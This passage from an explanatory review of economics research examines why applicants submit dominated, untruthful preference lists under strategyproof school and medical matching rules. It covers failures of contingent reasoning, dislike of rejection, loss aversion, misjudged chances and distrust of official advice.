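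In the medical students' task, misreporters earned $18.20 on average, while honest students earned $22.80. Part of this gap arose because students with low assigned scores both misreported more and earned less. But Rees-Jones and Skowronek found that misreporters still earned less than honest students with similar scores, and that the gap was widest among students with high scores.

### Do mostly harmless misreports matter?

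Artemov, Che and He (2017), in *Strategic 'Mistakes'*, emphasise that most of the dominated reports they found in Victoria had no effect on the outcome. On this view, misreports are common because they do applicants little harm. An applicant who is sure she won't get a scholarship doesn't bother to ask for one, and the match is about the same as if she had.

Shorrer and Sóvágó accept part of this, and the Hungarian budget cut supports it. But at least one obvious misrepresentation in eight in Hungary was costly, and hardly any would have been if applicants had given up on scholarships only when they had no chance of getting one. Many applicants were evidently too pessimistic or too sure of their forecasts. Further evidence comes from Mexico City, where Bobba and Frisancho told students how well they were likely to do in the exam. Those who had underrated themselves then listed more academic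 schools and were more likely to get into one. Hassidim and colleagues think these students had been leaving out schools they wanted, but Bobba and Frisancho think the students had learned something about their own academic ability and changed their minds about what suited them.

Much of the disagreement is about scale. The published Hungarian study finds that 11% of applicants pass up a free chance at a tuition waiver. If that share holds for all of the roughly 100,000 annual applicants, between about 1,400 and 2,100 lose a waiver they could have had. That is at most about 2% of applicants. An economist estimating average tastes could tolerate that, but an education ministry would have good reason to worry, since each of those students loses thousands of dollars and gets nothing in return.

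Misreports also affect other applicants. When a Hungarian applicant forgoes a funded place, the place goes to the next person in line, who tends to come from a poorer family. Many poorer applicants list only funded places, so some of those who benefit would otherwise not have gone to university. The mistakes therefore directed public money to people who needed it more and raised the number of students admitted.

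That good result depends on who makes the mistakes, and in other cases everyone involved loses. In Ana, Ben and Cy's district, when Ben lists Z first, Ana loses her place at X by ranking Y first. Her misreport also moves Cy from Y, his favourite, to X, so each ends up at the school the other wants.

Misreporting can also give some participants an unfair advantage over others, which strategyproof rules are supposed to prevent. Medical students who had taken advice from the NRMP's website were 12 percentage points more likely to be honest in the paid task. Whether or not the advice made them more honest, students who understand the rule gain places from those who don't, and Rees-Jones and Skowronek see no reason to reward people for understanding it.

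### Reading imperfect lists

Misreports that don't harm applicants can still mislead anyone who treats the lists as a record of what people want. Shorrer and Sóvágó give distance as an example. Children often have priority at schools near home, so families expect to get into those schools. If families move popular, distant schools down their lists because they expect to be rejected, a planner who takes the lists at face value will overestimate how much families care about living close to school.

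Economists who estimate preferences from such data can make the weaker assumption that the final match is stable. A match is stable if no student prefers another school that has a free place or has admitted someone with lower priority than hers. Where schools admit by exam score, this means each student has ended up at her favourite among the schools whose cutoff she met. Stability doesn't require her to have listed the other schools honestly.

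Suppose a student scores 70, and the cutoffs are 85 at school A, 65 at B and 50 at C. She lists B and then C, and gets B. An economist who assumes her list is honest and complete concludes that she likes A least. One who assumes stability concludes only that she prefers B to C, the two schools she could have attended. If she left A out because she knew she wouldn't get in, the first conclusion is wrong and the second still holds.

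Artemov and colleagues show in a model that this holds more generally when colleges rank applicants strictly. Such mistakes undermine estimates that assume honest lists but not those that assume a stable match. In a later draft, they allow for mistakes in equilibrium and find that outcomes still approach stability as the market grows.

The stability assumption fails when applicants misjudge their chances. If the cutoff at A turned out to be 68, the student could have had a place there, and an economist who assumes stability would wrongly infer that she prefers B. The method is therefore safest where applicants know their scores and last year's cutoffs predict this year's well. It also can't measure how much a student wants a school that is out of her reach, so a district can't use it alone to estimate how many rejected or discouraged families would come if a popular school added places.

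## Can people see that a strategy is dominant?

People may misreport because they can't see that honesty is their best strategy. Rees-Jones and Shorrer list this among eight candidate explanations, and they don't think researchers have settled on any of them.

Recognizing that a strategy is dominant takes contingent reasoning, which means working out the best choice separately for each possible situation. Suppose Ben prefers X to Z to Y. Cy has priority over him at X, so Ben may be tempted to put Z first. Under DA, whether X or Z would take him depends on the lists that Ana and Cy submit, which he can't see. He therefore has four cases to consider: both would take him, only X would, only Z would, or neither would.

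| | Honest list (X-Z-Y) | Z ranked first (Z-X-Y) |
|---|---|---|
| X and Z would both take Ben | X | Z |
| Only X would take him | X | X |
| Only Z would take him | Z | Z |
| Neither would take him | Y | Y |

In every row the honest list does at least as well, and in the first row it does better. But Ben can't see this by comparing the columns as wholes, because the worst possible result of the honest list (Y, his last choice) is worse than the best possible result of ranking Z first (a place at X). He has to compare the lists row by row, and unlike the reader, he has to work out the rows himself.

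Li makes the same point about the second-price auction. An honest bid may lose and earn nothing, while a higher bid may win at a very low price. The honest bid is never worse, but to see this, bidders must compare the two bids against the same rival bids. Li calls a mechanism obviously strategyproof if participants don't need to make this comparison, because even the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of deviating.

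People may be able to find a dominant strategy more easily by comparing similar strategies, one pair at a time. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, describes a bidder who values an object at $3.50 in an auction with whole-dollar bids, where a tie means no sale. Her best bid is $4. To see that it beats $7, she has to consider highest rival bids of $4, $5 and $6. To see that it beats $5, she only has to consider a highest rival bid of $4, in which case bidding $5 wins the object for more than it is worth to her. A bidder who keeps moving to the better of two neighbouring bids will end up at $4. Two rankings of schools are neighbours if they differ only by swapping two adjacent schools. Ben's two lists are neighbours, and they give different results in only one row. Zhang's paper is preliminary and mainly theoretical, so it is unclear how many people make such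 comparisons without prompting.

### A firm worth 20 or 120

Economists have mostly studied contingent reasoning with tasks simpler than ranking schools. One is the "acquiring a company" problem, which Samuelson and Bazerman introduced in 1985. In a two-value version, a firm is worth either 20 or 120 points to its seller, with equal chance, and 1.5 times as much to the buyer. The buyer names a price without knowing the value and gets the firm if the price is at least its value to the seller.

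| | Firm worth 20 | Firm worth 120 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer 20 | 30 − 20 = 10 | no sale, 0 | 5 |
| Offer 120 | 30 − 120 = −90 | 180 − 120 = 60 | −15 |

Other prices make no sense. A buyer who offers 70, for example, gets only the cheap firm and pays 50 too much for it. She should offer 20 unless she loves gambling.

Many people offer 120 or something in between. To find out why, Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019), in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, recruited American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. One group of 188 played the version above. Another group of 183 faced two firms, one worth 20 and the other worth 120, and named a single price for both. In this version an offer of 20 always earns 10, and an offer of 120 always loses 30, because the buyer gains 60 on one firm and loses 90 on the other. The researchers doubled the payoffs in the chance version so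 that its average payoffs matched these. Both groups had to consider the same four outcomes, but only the first group faced uncertainty.

Participants made 20 offers in rounds where the two values were far apart, then five where they were close together, such as 48 and 54. With close values the higher price is best, so nobody could succeed by always offering the lower one. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues counted people as successful if they made the best offer in the last five rounds of the first set and all five of the second. When the firm's value was left to chance, 20% succeeded, compared with 42% when there were two firms whose values were certain. Another group faced a single firm of known value, and 63% of them consistently offered exactly that value.

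The gap between the known firm and the chance version is therefore 43 percentage points. About half of it (21 points) appears when people have to consider two values instead of one, which adds computation. The other 22 points appear when chance is added. In a replication, however, uncertainty accounts for about 40% of the gap, and it accounts for about 70% when the gap is measured by the median participant's lost earnings. Even with one known firm, 37% of participants failed, so many mistakes have nothing to do with contingencies.

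The people who offered 120 may have done so because they enjoy risk. To test this, the researchers asked participants to choose between the gambles behind the offers, such as an even chance of 0 or 20 points and an even chance of losing 180 or winning 120. About 70% of participants never chose the riskier gamble in three such questions, and the difference between the groups remained after controlling for these choices. The rounds with close values are also evidence against this explanation, because the higher price is better there regardless of a person's attitude to risk. With chance involved, 48% got all five of those rounds right, compared with 65% when both firms were certain.

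Participants also wrote advice for a future player and could earn money if that player followed it. Only 27% of those in the chance version mentioned all four outcomes, compared with 52% in the version without chance. People who mentioned all four had succeeded far more often, and controlling for whether they did so halved the gap in success between the two versions. In the chance version, 13% focused on the large gain from buying the valuable firm. Most of them rejected the same gamble as an offer of 120 when it was spelled out, so they had probably neglected the loss of 90 when making offers. The advice is only indirect evidence of what people were thinking, since those who understood the task also had more to write about.

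Reading the advice helped participants much more when the firms' values were certain than when they depended on chance. About 40 new participants in each version saw five pieces of advice before they began, and nearly all of them saw at least one that covered all four outcomes. In the version with certain values 73% then succeeded, compared with only 24% in the version with chance. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues treat this difference as speculative because they had not designed the experiment to compare advice.

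### A vote that seldom counts

Replacing one uncertain firm with two certain ones makes the payoff certain and also spares people from imagining events that may never happen, so the experiment can't show which change helped. Niederle and Vespa (2023), in *Cognitive Limitations*, review other experiments that help to separate the two.

In one experiment, a jar holds seven red balls and three blue ones, and a computer draws a ball without showing it to the participant. She then votes on its colour in a committee with two computer players, and she wins a prize if the majority is right. She knows that one computer player always votes red and the other always votes for the true colour. If the ball is red, both vote red and her vote changes nothing. If it is blue, they disagree and she decides. Voting blue therefore always wins the prize, while voting red wins it 70% of the time. Voting blue is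 weakly dominant, like submitting an honest list under DA, and in both settings the participant's choice matters only in some cases.

About 15% of participants voted blue, and most chose the more common colour. The experimenters, Esponda and Vespa, then described the same rules differently, telling participants that their vote would count only if the computer players disagreed, and that otherwise the committee would adopt the colour both computers had chosen. Now 54% voted blue. Participants knew no more about the ball than before, so a change in uncertainty about the payoff can't explain the improvement. Evidently, many people could work out the right vote once someone pointed them to the case that mattered, but hadn't thought of that case themselves. The 46% who still voted wrongly must have had some other difficulty.

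Practice with the separate cases doesn't seem to teach people to imagine them. In an earlier version from 2014, Esponda and Vespa let participants see how the computer players had voted before voting themselves. When the computer players disagreed, about 75% of participants voted correctly. After many such rounds, participants went back to voting without this information, and only about 20% voted correctly.

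Asking people to predict what others will do can also help. In the prisoner's dilemma each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet many people cooperate. Niederle and Vespa cite an experiment by Croson in which participants cooperated much less when they first had to predict the other player's move. Some later experiments found that asking for predictions made no difference, so this prompt is less dependable than the one in the voting task.

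### When there is nothing to calculate

The voter has to work out her payoffs before she can compare them, but Niederle and Vespa also describe a task in which the payoffs are given. A jar holds 30 red balls and 60 that are yellow or blue in an unknown mix. One option pays $10 if the drawn ball is yellow or blue, and the other pays $10 if it is red or blue. A blue ball pays $10 either way, so the choice should depend only on whether one would rather bet on yellow or on red. Under what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle, one should ignore any event in which the choice makes no difference.

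Esponda and Vespa presented the choice in this standard form and also in a form that described the blue balls separately. The second form told participants that a blue ball would pay $10 whatever they chose, and that otherwise they would win by betting correctly on yellow or red. The two forms are equivalent, but 42% of participants chose differently in them. Neither form requires arithmetic, so trouble with arithmetic can't explain the difference.

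Inconsistent choices may not be mistakes, though. A person who prefers known odds has good reason to choose yellow-or-blue in the first form, where exactly 60 of the 90 balls win, and red in the second, where red is the bet with known odds. She would then violate Savage's principle because she doesn't accept it. Niederle and Vespa acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether participants want to follow the principle. The voting task is better evidence of error, because voting red only lowers a participant's chance of winning.

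These are small, artificial problems, and Niederle and Vespa say they can only speculate about more complex settings. The link to auctions is somewhat firmer. In *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, Esponda and Vespa (2024) studied overbidding among other anomalies, and they attribute much of what they found to the difference between the standard presentation and one that focuses on the cases where the choice matters. Vespa is an author of the review and of all the main experiments in it, but it also cites other teams who found similar effects in voting, public-goods and market experiments.

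Some problems are hard even without contingencies. Zhang's example is Sudoku, which involves no chance and no other players but is hard because one has to search through the possible ways to fill the grid. An applicant ranking seven schools can order them in 5,040 ways, so even one who knew exactly what everyone else would submit might not find a best list by trial and error.

### Are better reasoners more honest?

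If people misreport because they find contingent reasoning hard, better reasoners should be more honest under a strategyproof rule. As predicted, the medical students in Rees-Jones and Skowronek's gift-card task who did worse on a test of logical reasoning misreported more. Freer and colleagues made the same prediction for DA in Colchester but found the opposite. After ranking the schools, their participants solved visual pattern puzzles called Raven's matrices, earning up to 4 pounds for correct answers. Across all 540 parents and students, each additional correct answer out of 12 was associated with about 10% lower odds of submitting the honest list.

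This result is weaker evidence about strategyproof rules than it sounds, because it pools participants under DA with participants under two rules that are not strategyproof, where a good reasoner may have grounds to misreport. Among the 108 parents under DA, each correct answer was associated with about 15% lower odds of honesty, but an association that strong would appear by chance about 5% of the time. Among the two groups of students under DA, there was hardly any association. Freer and colleagues conclude that the pattern holds under all the rules, but their estimates for parents under the rule that minimizes the sum of ranks show the opposite pattern. The pooled association is also less certain when a longer version of the test is used, though that analysis leaves out one group of students because of a programming error.

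The two experiments may not conflict. Under DA, parents with higher scores tended to get slightly better schools, even though they were apparently less honest. Their misreports can't have caused this, because no misreport can help under DA. More likely, many of the misreports were harmless. Participants in Colchester knew where they stood at each school, so a good reasoner could often tell which schools were out of reach and move them down the list without getting a worse school. For the medical students, any misreport lowered expected earnings. Good reasoners may be better at noticing whether a misreport will hurt them.

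Honesty by default could also explain the Colchester result, since a participant who gave the task little thought could copy the order in which the schools appeared. Someone who thought a little harder might worry about popular schools and move them down, and only someone who worked through all the cases would return to the honest list. If so, honesty would first fall and then rise with reasoning ability, and a study could find either trend depending on whom it recruited. Pattern puzzles are also an indirect measure of contingent reasoning. A more direct test would give the same people the voting task and a DA task in which every misreport lowers the participant's payoff.

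## Do people who misreport want something the theory leaves out?

Suppose a student ranks school B above school A under DA, even though A is worth 10 to her and B is worth 5. She has a one-in-ten chance of getting into A and is certain to get into B. Her ranking gets her B, which is worth 5. If she ranked A first, she would end up at A a tenth of the time and at B otherwise, which is worth 5.5 on average.

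A student who prefers A but ranks B first may not have realized that ranking A first wouldn't hurt her chances at B, which would be a failure of contingent reasoning. But an honest list is a dominant strategy only if she cares solely about where she ends up. If she also dreads a rejection letter from A, ranking B first may be the best thing she can do. Rees-Jones and Shorrer sort explanations by whether people misread their incentives, have preferences that the standard theory ignores, or misjudge their chances. Advice to rank A first would help a student who had misread the rules, but it could make one who dreads rejection worse off by her own standards.

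### Good play in the wrong game

The student may have learned her tactic under a different procedure. Rees-Jones and Shorrer point out that DA is rare, while procedures like immediate acceptance, where ranking a long shot first can hurt a student's chances at her other choices, are fairly common. Most people would therefore learn from experience to avoid long shots. Others may mistake DA for one of these procedures when they read the instructions.

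Cason and Plott (2014) offered an explanation of this type for a different strategyproof procedure, which economists use to find out what an object is worth to its owner. The owner names the lowest price she would accept, a random device draws a price, and she sells at the drawn price if it is at least as high as hers. She should name her true value, for the same reason that a bidder in a second-price auction should bid hers. If she wrongly believes that she will receive the price she names, she will ask for more, as any seller would. Her tastes are ordinary, but an economist who took her answer at face value would overestimate what the object is worth to her.

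If applicants treat DA as immediate acceptance, their misreports should look like sensible play under immediate acceptance, and many do. Most misreporters in Chen and Sönmez's main version of DA moved a small school down, and the Colchester parents behaved much the same under three different rules. But nearly every other explanation also predicts that people will avoid popular schools. Rees-Jones and Shorrer know of no study whose main purpose was to test this explanation, and they suspect that is because it is hard to separate from the others.

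A student can also understand DA and still make a mistake by treating each line of the form as if it were her last. A is then worth a tenth of 10, or 1, and B is worth 5, so she ranks B first. She forgets that she would still get B if A rejected her. Wang and co-authors, whose work Rees-Jones and Shorrer describe, used this idea to explain college applications in Ningxia, a region of China that uses DA with a capped list. The most common kind of first choice there was a college that was almost certain to admit the student, and a majority of students ranked some less selective college above a more selective one. Neither pattern proves a mistake, since a student may prefer a less selective college. But Wang and co-authors estimated that the line-by-line model fits about half of the students better than a fully rational model does. They compared only those two models, so their estimate doesn't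 show how well a model of disappointment would have fit.

### Not wanting to be rejected

Now suppose that the student understands everything. Meisner (2022), in *Report-dependent utility and strategy-proofness*, assumes that applicants enjoy getting what they put first and dislike rejections. Her payoff from a school s that she ranked in position r is then

v(s) + ρ(r),

where v(s) is what the school itself is worth to her and ρ(r) is an extra amount that falls as r increases. Say that getting her stated first choice gives her an extra b, and getting her second choice gives her nothing extra. Ranking B first is worth 5 + b for certain. Ranking A first is worth 5.5 + 0.1b, because she has the pleasure of a first choice only when A admits her. B first is better as soon as b exceeds about 0.56, which is only a ninth of what B is worth.

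Pride is one source of such feelings. Rees-Jones and Shorrer report anecdotally that medical students regularly hear that they should call their match their first choice even if it wasn't. Students can also have a financial reason to misreport. Meisner notes that some private universities in Turkey reduce tuition for students who rank them near the top, so an honest list isn't a dominant strategy there, even for someone with no pride.

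Even a slight pleasure in getting a highly ranked choice can change which list is best for a student who thinks she knows where she will end up. Suppose she picks last in a serial dictatorship with as many prizes as people, and everyone has the same tastes. She will get whatever the others leave, whichever list she submits. Any pleasure in getting her first choice is then enough reason to rank the prizes from most to least likely to be left over, which probably means worst first. In Li's serial dictatorship experiment, 18% of the lists from people with the lowest priority score ranked the prizes in exactly reverse order, while none of the lists from people with the highest score did. But Meisner also proved that if every combination of acceptances and rejections has some chance of occurring, a weak enough feeling about rank will leave the honest list optimal.

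School administrators in Cambridge, Massachusetts, told Kloosterman and Troyan that parents just don't like getting something they ranked low. In *Rankings-Dependent Preferences* (2023), they tried to measure this dislike directly. Money prizes can't test for it, because a dollar is worth the same wherever someone ranked it, so they used real goods. Participants first stated how much money they would accept in place of each of 20 objects. Later, in groups of five, they ranked a backpack, a water bottle, a notebook, a mug and a set of pens. Each person received one of these under either random serial dictatorship or immediate acceptance, and then valued it again.

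Under serial dictatorship, people who received their stated first choice valued it at $2.87 more than before, on average. The change shrank almost steadily down the list, and people who received their fifth choice valued it at $0.69 less. Under immediate acceptance, people who received their first choice valued it at only about $0.60 more, and the averages show no clear trend, although rank did predict the change once Kloosterman and Troyan controlled for attitudes to risk and other factors. They call the results mixed. The pattern under serial dictatorship could also arise if people cared nothing about rank, because someone who came to like the mug more between the two valuations would both rank it higher and value it more afterwards.

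Under serial dictatorship, 40% of participants ranked the goods in the order of their earlier valuations, compared with the 55% to 85% that Kloosterman and Troyan quote for experiments with DA. The lower rate is consistent with participants not wanting to receive a good they had ranked low. It could also be because they changed their minds about the goods, or because they had no payment table to copy their ranking from.

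If the feeling is real, Boston's old headline figure for reported first choices has some value, because parents would enjoy getting whatever they listed first, even if they chose it strategically. Kloosterman and Troyan give an example with three people who have identical tastes. Immediate acceptance produces more total satisfaction than serial dictatorship in this example because one person ranks her second-favourite good first and gets it. In their experiment, though, total satisfaction was no higher under immediate acceptance.

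People probably don't misreport mainly to avoid finding out that they weren't good enough. Meisner points to Mexico City, where students know their exam scores and the authorities publish each school's cutoff after the match. A student who left a school off her list can still look up whether it would have admitted her.

### Not wanting to hope

Expectations-based loss aversion resembles a dislike of rejection, but here the student wants to avoid having her hopes disappointed. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin developed the general theory, in which people compare what they get with what they expected to get. Two teams independently applied it to strategyproof matching: Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin, in *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, and Meisner and von Wangenheim (2022), in *Loss aversion in strategy-proof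 school-choice mechanisms*. If the student ranks A first, she spends the spring with some hope of A and is disappointed when she gets B, whereas if she ranks B first, she expects B and gets it.

Let p be the chance that A admits her. With A ranked first, she gets A with probability p and feels a gain of 5 compared with B, which she had expected with probability 1 − p. With probability 1 − p she gets B and feels a loss of 5 compared with A, which she had expected with probability p. The gain and the loss therefore both carry the weight p(1 − p), and they would cancel out if she felt them equally. Write Λ for the weight she puts on losses minus the weight she puts on gains. Ranking A first is then worth

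5 + 5p − 5Λp(1 − p).

With Λ = 2 and p = 0.1, this comes to 5 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 4.6, which is less than the 5 she gets by ranking B first.

| Chance of getting into A | A first, without the feelings | A first, with Λ = 2 | B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 25% | 6.25 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | 9.5 | 8.6 | 5 |

She should rank A first only if p is greater than 1 − 1/Λ, which is one half in this case. Up to a point, better odds make the honest list less attractive, because she hopes for A more with a 25% chance than with a 10% chance, and still usually gets B.

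That condition does not depend on how much she values the schools. If A were worth 100 instead of 10, ranking it first would be worth −2.6, and she would still choose B. It is hard to believe that many people would refuse a one-in-ten chance at something twenty times as good when they could take it without hurting their other chances.

The honest list is always best if Λ is 1 or less. By a common rule of thumb, losses hurt about twice as much as gains please. If gains count as much as the outcome itself, a ratio of 2 makes Λ exactly 1, and the Λ of 2 in the example requires a ratio of 3. Meisner and von Wangenheim cite a meta-analysis of more than 150 articles in which the average ratio was between 1.8 and 2.1, and about 38% of the estimates were above 2. On those figures, a typical person would be honest, but a sizeable minority might not be.

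The explanation also requires the student to foresee that a different list would give her different hopes. In another version of Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, her expectations stay fixed while she considers alternatives, and nobody would submit a dominated list.

### Looking for loss aversion in the data

Loss aversion should produce a recognizable pattern in people's lists. Meisner and von Wangenheim prove that a sufficiently loss-averse applicant may put a lesser school first, but that if she does, she will list the schools she prefers to it in reverse order and the schools she likes less in their true order. She will never put her favourite first and misorder the rest, because if she were willing to give up some chance of her second-favourite school to avoid disappointment, she would be even more willing to give up some chance of her favourite.

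With four prizes, 7 of the 23 possible misreports fit this pattern. In Li's serial dictatorship data, 29% of lists were misreports, and a little over half of those fit, much more than if people misreported at random. But nobody thinks people misreport at random, and someone who had confused DA with immediate acceptance might also make the most common misreport, a swap of the top two prizes. The complete reversals by people with the lowest scores fit both loss aversion and a dislike of rejection, as Meisner acknowledges. Dreyfuss and colleagues reanalysed the same experiment and concluded more cautiously that the seemingly dominated choices "may be partly intentional".

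In a later experiment, which Kloosterman and Troyan summarize, Dreyfuss and a different set of co-authors ran DA in four versions. Participants either submitted a list or made decisions step by step, and they either applied to schools or received offers from them. Honesty was more common in the versions where loss aversion predicts it. But participants misreported much more overall than loss aversion could account for, and the experimenters called loss aversion an incomplete explanation. Some participants may just have misunderstood the game.

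Chen, Katuščák and colleagues (2025), in *Does disappointment aversion explain non-truthful reporting in strategy-proof mechanisms?*, designed an experiment to remove that possibility. They reduced matching to a simple choice with two possible outcomes, in which a participant says which prize she wants if both turn out to be available. They found only a small difference between a treatment in which disappointment could affect the answer and one in which it couldn't. Kloosterman and Troyan, describing an earlier version of the work, report that nearly everyone was honest and that there was no evidence that loss aversion caused the misreports.

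This is the cleanest test so far, and it counts against loss aversion as a major cause of misreporting in the laboratory. It's weaker evidence about real admissions, because a family may spend months hoping for a school, and missing out on a few euros in a session that ends within the hour is a small disappointment by comparison. The design also can't detect the feelings that Kloosterman and Troyan were looking for, because it uses money prizes.

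### Misjudged chances

The student might have no special feelings and simply believe that A will never admit her, so she skips it to save the effort of filling in another line. If she is right, the omission is harmless. If A would have admitted her, she misjudged her chances, although she may understand the rule perfectly. Meisner reports that in Mexico City, 23% of the students who didn't rank their apparent favourite first would have got into it if they had.

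Overconfidence can lead to this error or prevent it. A student who is too sure of her forecasts will treat a 5% chance as zero and drop the school, but one who thinks too highly of herself will keep it on her list, as the overconfident medical students did. Correcting her opinion of herself may therefore lead her to drop it. *Beyond Strategy-Proofness*, an article on a research blog, describes a study in which correcting lower-ranked students' overconfidence often led to more dominated misreports, apparently because their overconfidence had made them report honestly.

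When applicants can list only a few schools, overestimating their chances can leave them without a place. Rees-Jones and Shorrer describe a study of school admissions in Chile in which about 20% of applicants submitted lists that gave them more than a 30% chance of getting no place. Surveys suggested that many of these applicants had overestimated their chances.

Another error about chances is correlation neglect, which means treating related events as if they were independent. Rees-Jones and co-authors illustrate it with a student who can list only two of three schools. The schools are worth 3, 2 and 1 to her, and they admit anyone whose exam score is at least 50, 45 and 0, respectively. She doesn't know her score yet, and it is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99. If the best school rejects her, her score is below 50, so the second-best school will admit her only one time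 in ten. If she neglects this correlation, she uses her overall 55% chance of scoring at least 45 instead, which makes the second-best school look like a good second choice. Listing the best and worst schools is worth 2 on average, while listing the top two is worth 1.6 and leaves her with no school 45% of the time.

Correlation neglect makes people too bold, whereas under most of the other explanations they are too timid. It also affects which schools people list, not the order they list them in, so it can't explain why anyone who prefers A would rank B above it.

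### Is a dominated report an error?

Evidence from participants whose favourite school was certain to admit them suggests that many misreports in the laboratory are errors. These participants could rank that school first without risking rejection or disappointment, so avoiding either gave them no reason to misreport. Yet a third of the Colchester students in this position failed to rank their favourite first under DA. Hardly any parents made that mistake, so their other misreports may have had more to do with feelings, or with knowing which schools were out of reach.

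The other kind of evidence comes from people who understand the rule. In *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues, 2024), 542 people played ten rounds of DA against computers and then answered 18 questions about what strategyproofness implies. People who scored below about 75% to 80% ranked the prizes honestly in roughly half of the rounds. Above that level, most were honest in 80% to 100% of rounds. If disappointment were the main reason for misreporting, people who understood the rule would have kept misreporting. The comparison isn't randomized, so people who do well on the test may differ in other ways, and playing against computers gives people little reason for pride or shame. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that most misreports in experiments like this one are deliberate.

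Evidence that people misreport deliberately is harder to link to a particular feeling. Meisner and von Wangenheim's model and Meisner's solo model lead to different conclusions when the details of the choice between A and B change.

| Change to the example | Student who dislikes rejection | Student with Λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A becomes worth 100 | Ranks A first, unless a first choice is worth more than 10.6 extra to her | Still ranks B first |
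| She learns that A will certainly reject her | Ranks B first, and would pay a little to do so | Doesn't care which comes first |
| B becomes as unlikely to admit her as A | Ranks A first | Still puts B above A |

Meisner cites a 2013 experiment by Klijn and co-authors in which people misreported more when they had only a weak preference between schools. That is evidence against loss aversion, though a confused person who weighs value against risk would behave the same way. He also mentions applicants to German medical programmes, who must submit three lists to three procedures and sometimes deliberately make the lists contradict each other. Contradictory lists make the outcome more uncertain, which a loss-averse person would want to avoid.

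Li found that people misreport much less when they take turns picking from the remaining prizes than when they submit a ranked list. This doesn't settle the question either, because picking in turn removes several possible reasons to misreport at once. People don't have to work through hypothetical cases, but they also don't have to fear rejection or try to keep hoping for a prize they might not get.

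Misunderstanding the rules and disliking rejection can lead to similar behaviour, but they call for different remedies. Explanation and advice are suited to misunderstandings. They will do little for a student who knows she can ask for A without hurting her chances elsewhere and would still prefer not to. If Λ is 2, a counsellor who talks her into asking makes her worse off, taking her from 5 to 4.6. Meisner suggests telling applicants afterwards which schools would have admitted them, whatever they listed, so that they couldn't avoid the news by misreporting. He is less sure about announcing that rejections are common, because it might make a rejection hurt less but could also make people prouder of avoiding one.

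It isn't obvious that a designer should defer to these feelings, even where they exist. Rees-Jones and Shorrer leave open whether loss aversion is a preference or a bias. A student who gives up a chance at several years in a better school to avoid a brief disappointment may have weighed the two correctly, or she may have overestimated how bad the disappointment would feel. Her caution also affects who gets in. In Meisner and von Wangenheim's model, students who are more loss averse or less confident than their peers lose places at elite schools to weaker but bolder applicants, so a strategyproof rule no longer levels the playing field.

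Some feelings favour honesty. Brown, Park and Velez (2026), in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, studied a rule for a principal and workers that had two equilibria in dominant strategies, one that the designer wanted and one that was better for the workers. When the experimenters presented a misreport as an explicit lie, more workers reported truthfully. Under DA, a similar label might lead applicants who believe their list makes no difference to report truthfully. But the label would be unfair to an applicant who ranks B first because she dreads hearing from A, since she isn't trying to deceive anyone.

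## What if people do not believe the rules?

A student may understand everything a district tells her about DA and still not believe it. She might doubt that the rule makes honesty safe. She might accept that it does but suspect that officials won't follow it. Or she might expect them to follow it but worry about what else they will do with her list. If she is right, misreporting may be her best strategy.

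### When the official advice is wrong

Organisers have sometimes told participants that honesty was safe when it wasn't. The administrators of the medical match said this about the old version, in which the hospitals proposed. According to Rees-Jones and Shorrer, they had adopted that version in response to critics who noticed that the first procedure could penalise students for giving a high rank to a hospital that was unlikely to take them.

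Suppose two students, Ana and Cy, are applying to two hospitals with one place each. Ana prefers X to Y, and Cy prefers Y to X. Hospital X prefers Cy, and hospital Y prefers Ana. If both students are honest, X makes its offer to Cy and Y makes its offer to Ana. Neither student gets a better offer, so both end up with their second choice. Now suppose Ana leaves Y off her list. Y makes its offer to Cy instead, Cy gives up X to accept it, and X then makes its offer to Ana. Ana gets her first choice because she hid that she would have accepted Y.

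In 1995, critics accused the NRMP of breaking its promise. *Transparent matching mechanisms* (Möller, 2026) notes that independent researchers later confirmed the charge.

Google made a similar claim when it began to auction advertising. Li quotes its promise to use Nobel Prize-winning theory to eliminate "that feeling you've paid too much". But Google was selling several positions on a page, and each advertiser paid roughly the next bid below her own. Suppose the top position brings 100 clicks and the second brings 80, and a click is worth 10 dollars to an advertiser whose two rivals bid 8 and 2. If she bids 10, she gets the top position at 8 dollars a click and makes 200 dollars. If she bids 5, she gets the second position at 2 dollars a click and makes 640.

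Li believes both claims were honest mistakes, but most medical students and advertisers had no way to tell these false assurances from true ones.

### Outwitting "the system"

In 2012, Denver and New Orleans each introduced a single application form for nearly all its public schools and matched students to schools using an algorithm similar to the NRMP's. *Common Enrollment, Parents, and School Choice*, a 2015 report by Gross, DeArmond and Denice of the Center on Reinventing Public Education (CRPE), draws on conversations with 48 parents in Denver and 21 in New Orleans, mostly in focus groups.

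Parents in both cities had heard that they should fill every line of the form, but few could reconcile this advice with how they thought the algorithm worked. Some listed only one or two schools because they feared that a longer list would show they were content with an unpopular school, and that "the system" would then skip their first choices and use their child to fill an empty seat.

Under DA, a student's fourth choice has no effect on her chances at her first. But the fear that it does was reasonable, because it fairly describes the old medical match, where Ana missed her first choice because she had listed her second. Parents in New Orleans also had local reasons for suspicion. In an interview with Prothero (2015), *What Do Parents Think About Algorithms Choosing Schools for Their Kids?*, Gross recalled that some principals had been selective about which children they enrolled before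 the reform. She also said that the cities had told parents to list their preferences without explaining how the algorithm worked, and she doubted that parents would trust the advice until someone explained it.

The researchers recruited parents through a school fair, an advocacy group and a district office, so the conversations show that this fear exists but not how common it is. Short lists are poor evidence of distrust. Most parents in both cities listed three schools or fewer, but children in Denver have a default neighbourhood school, and some parents in both cities said that few schools were worth listing. CRPE found that families in Camden, New Jersey, generally trusted a similar system to be fair, yet most of them also listed only one or two schools of a possible ten.

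In Denver, 93% of applicants who listed one school got a match, compared with more than 97% of those who listed five. Families who listed a single school may have chosen one where they were likely to get in, so this difference doesn't measure how much a short list lowers the chance of a match.

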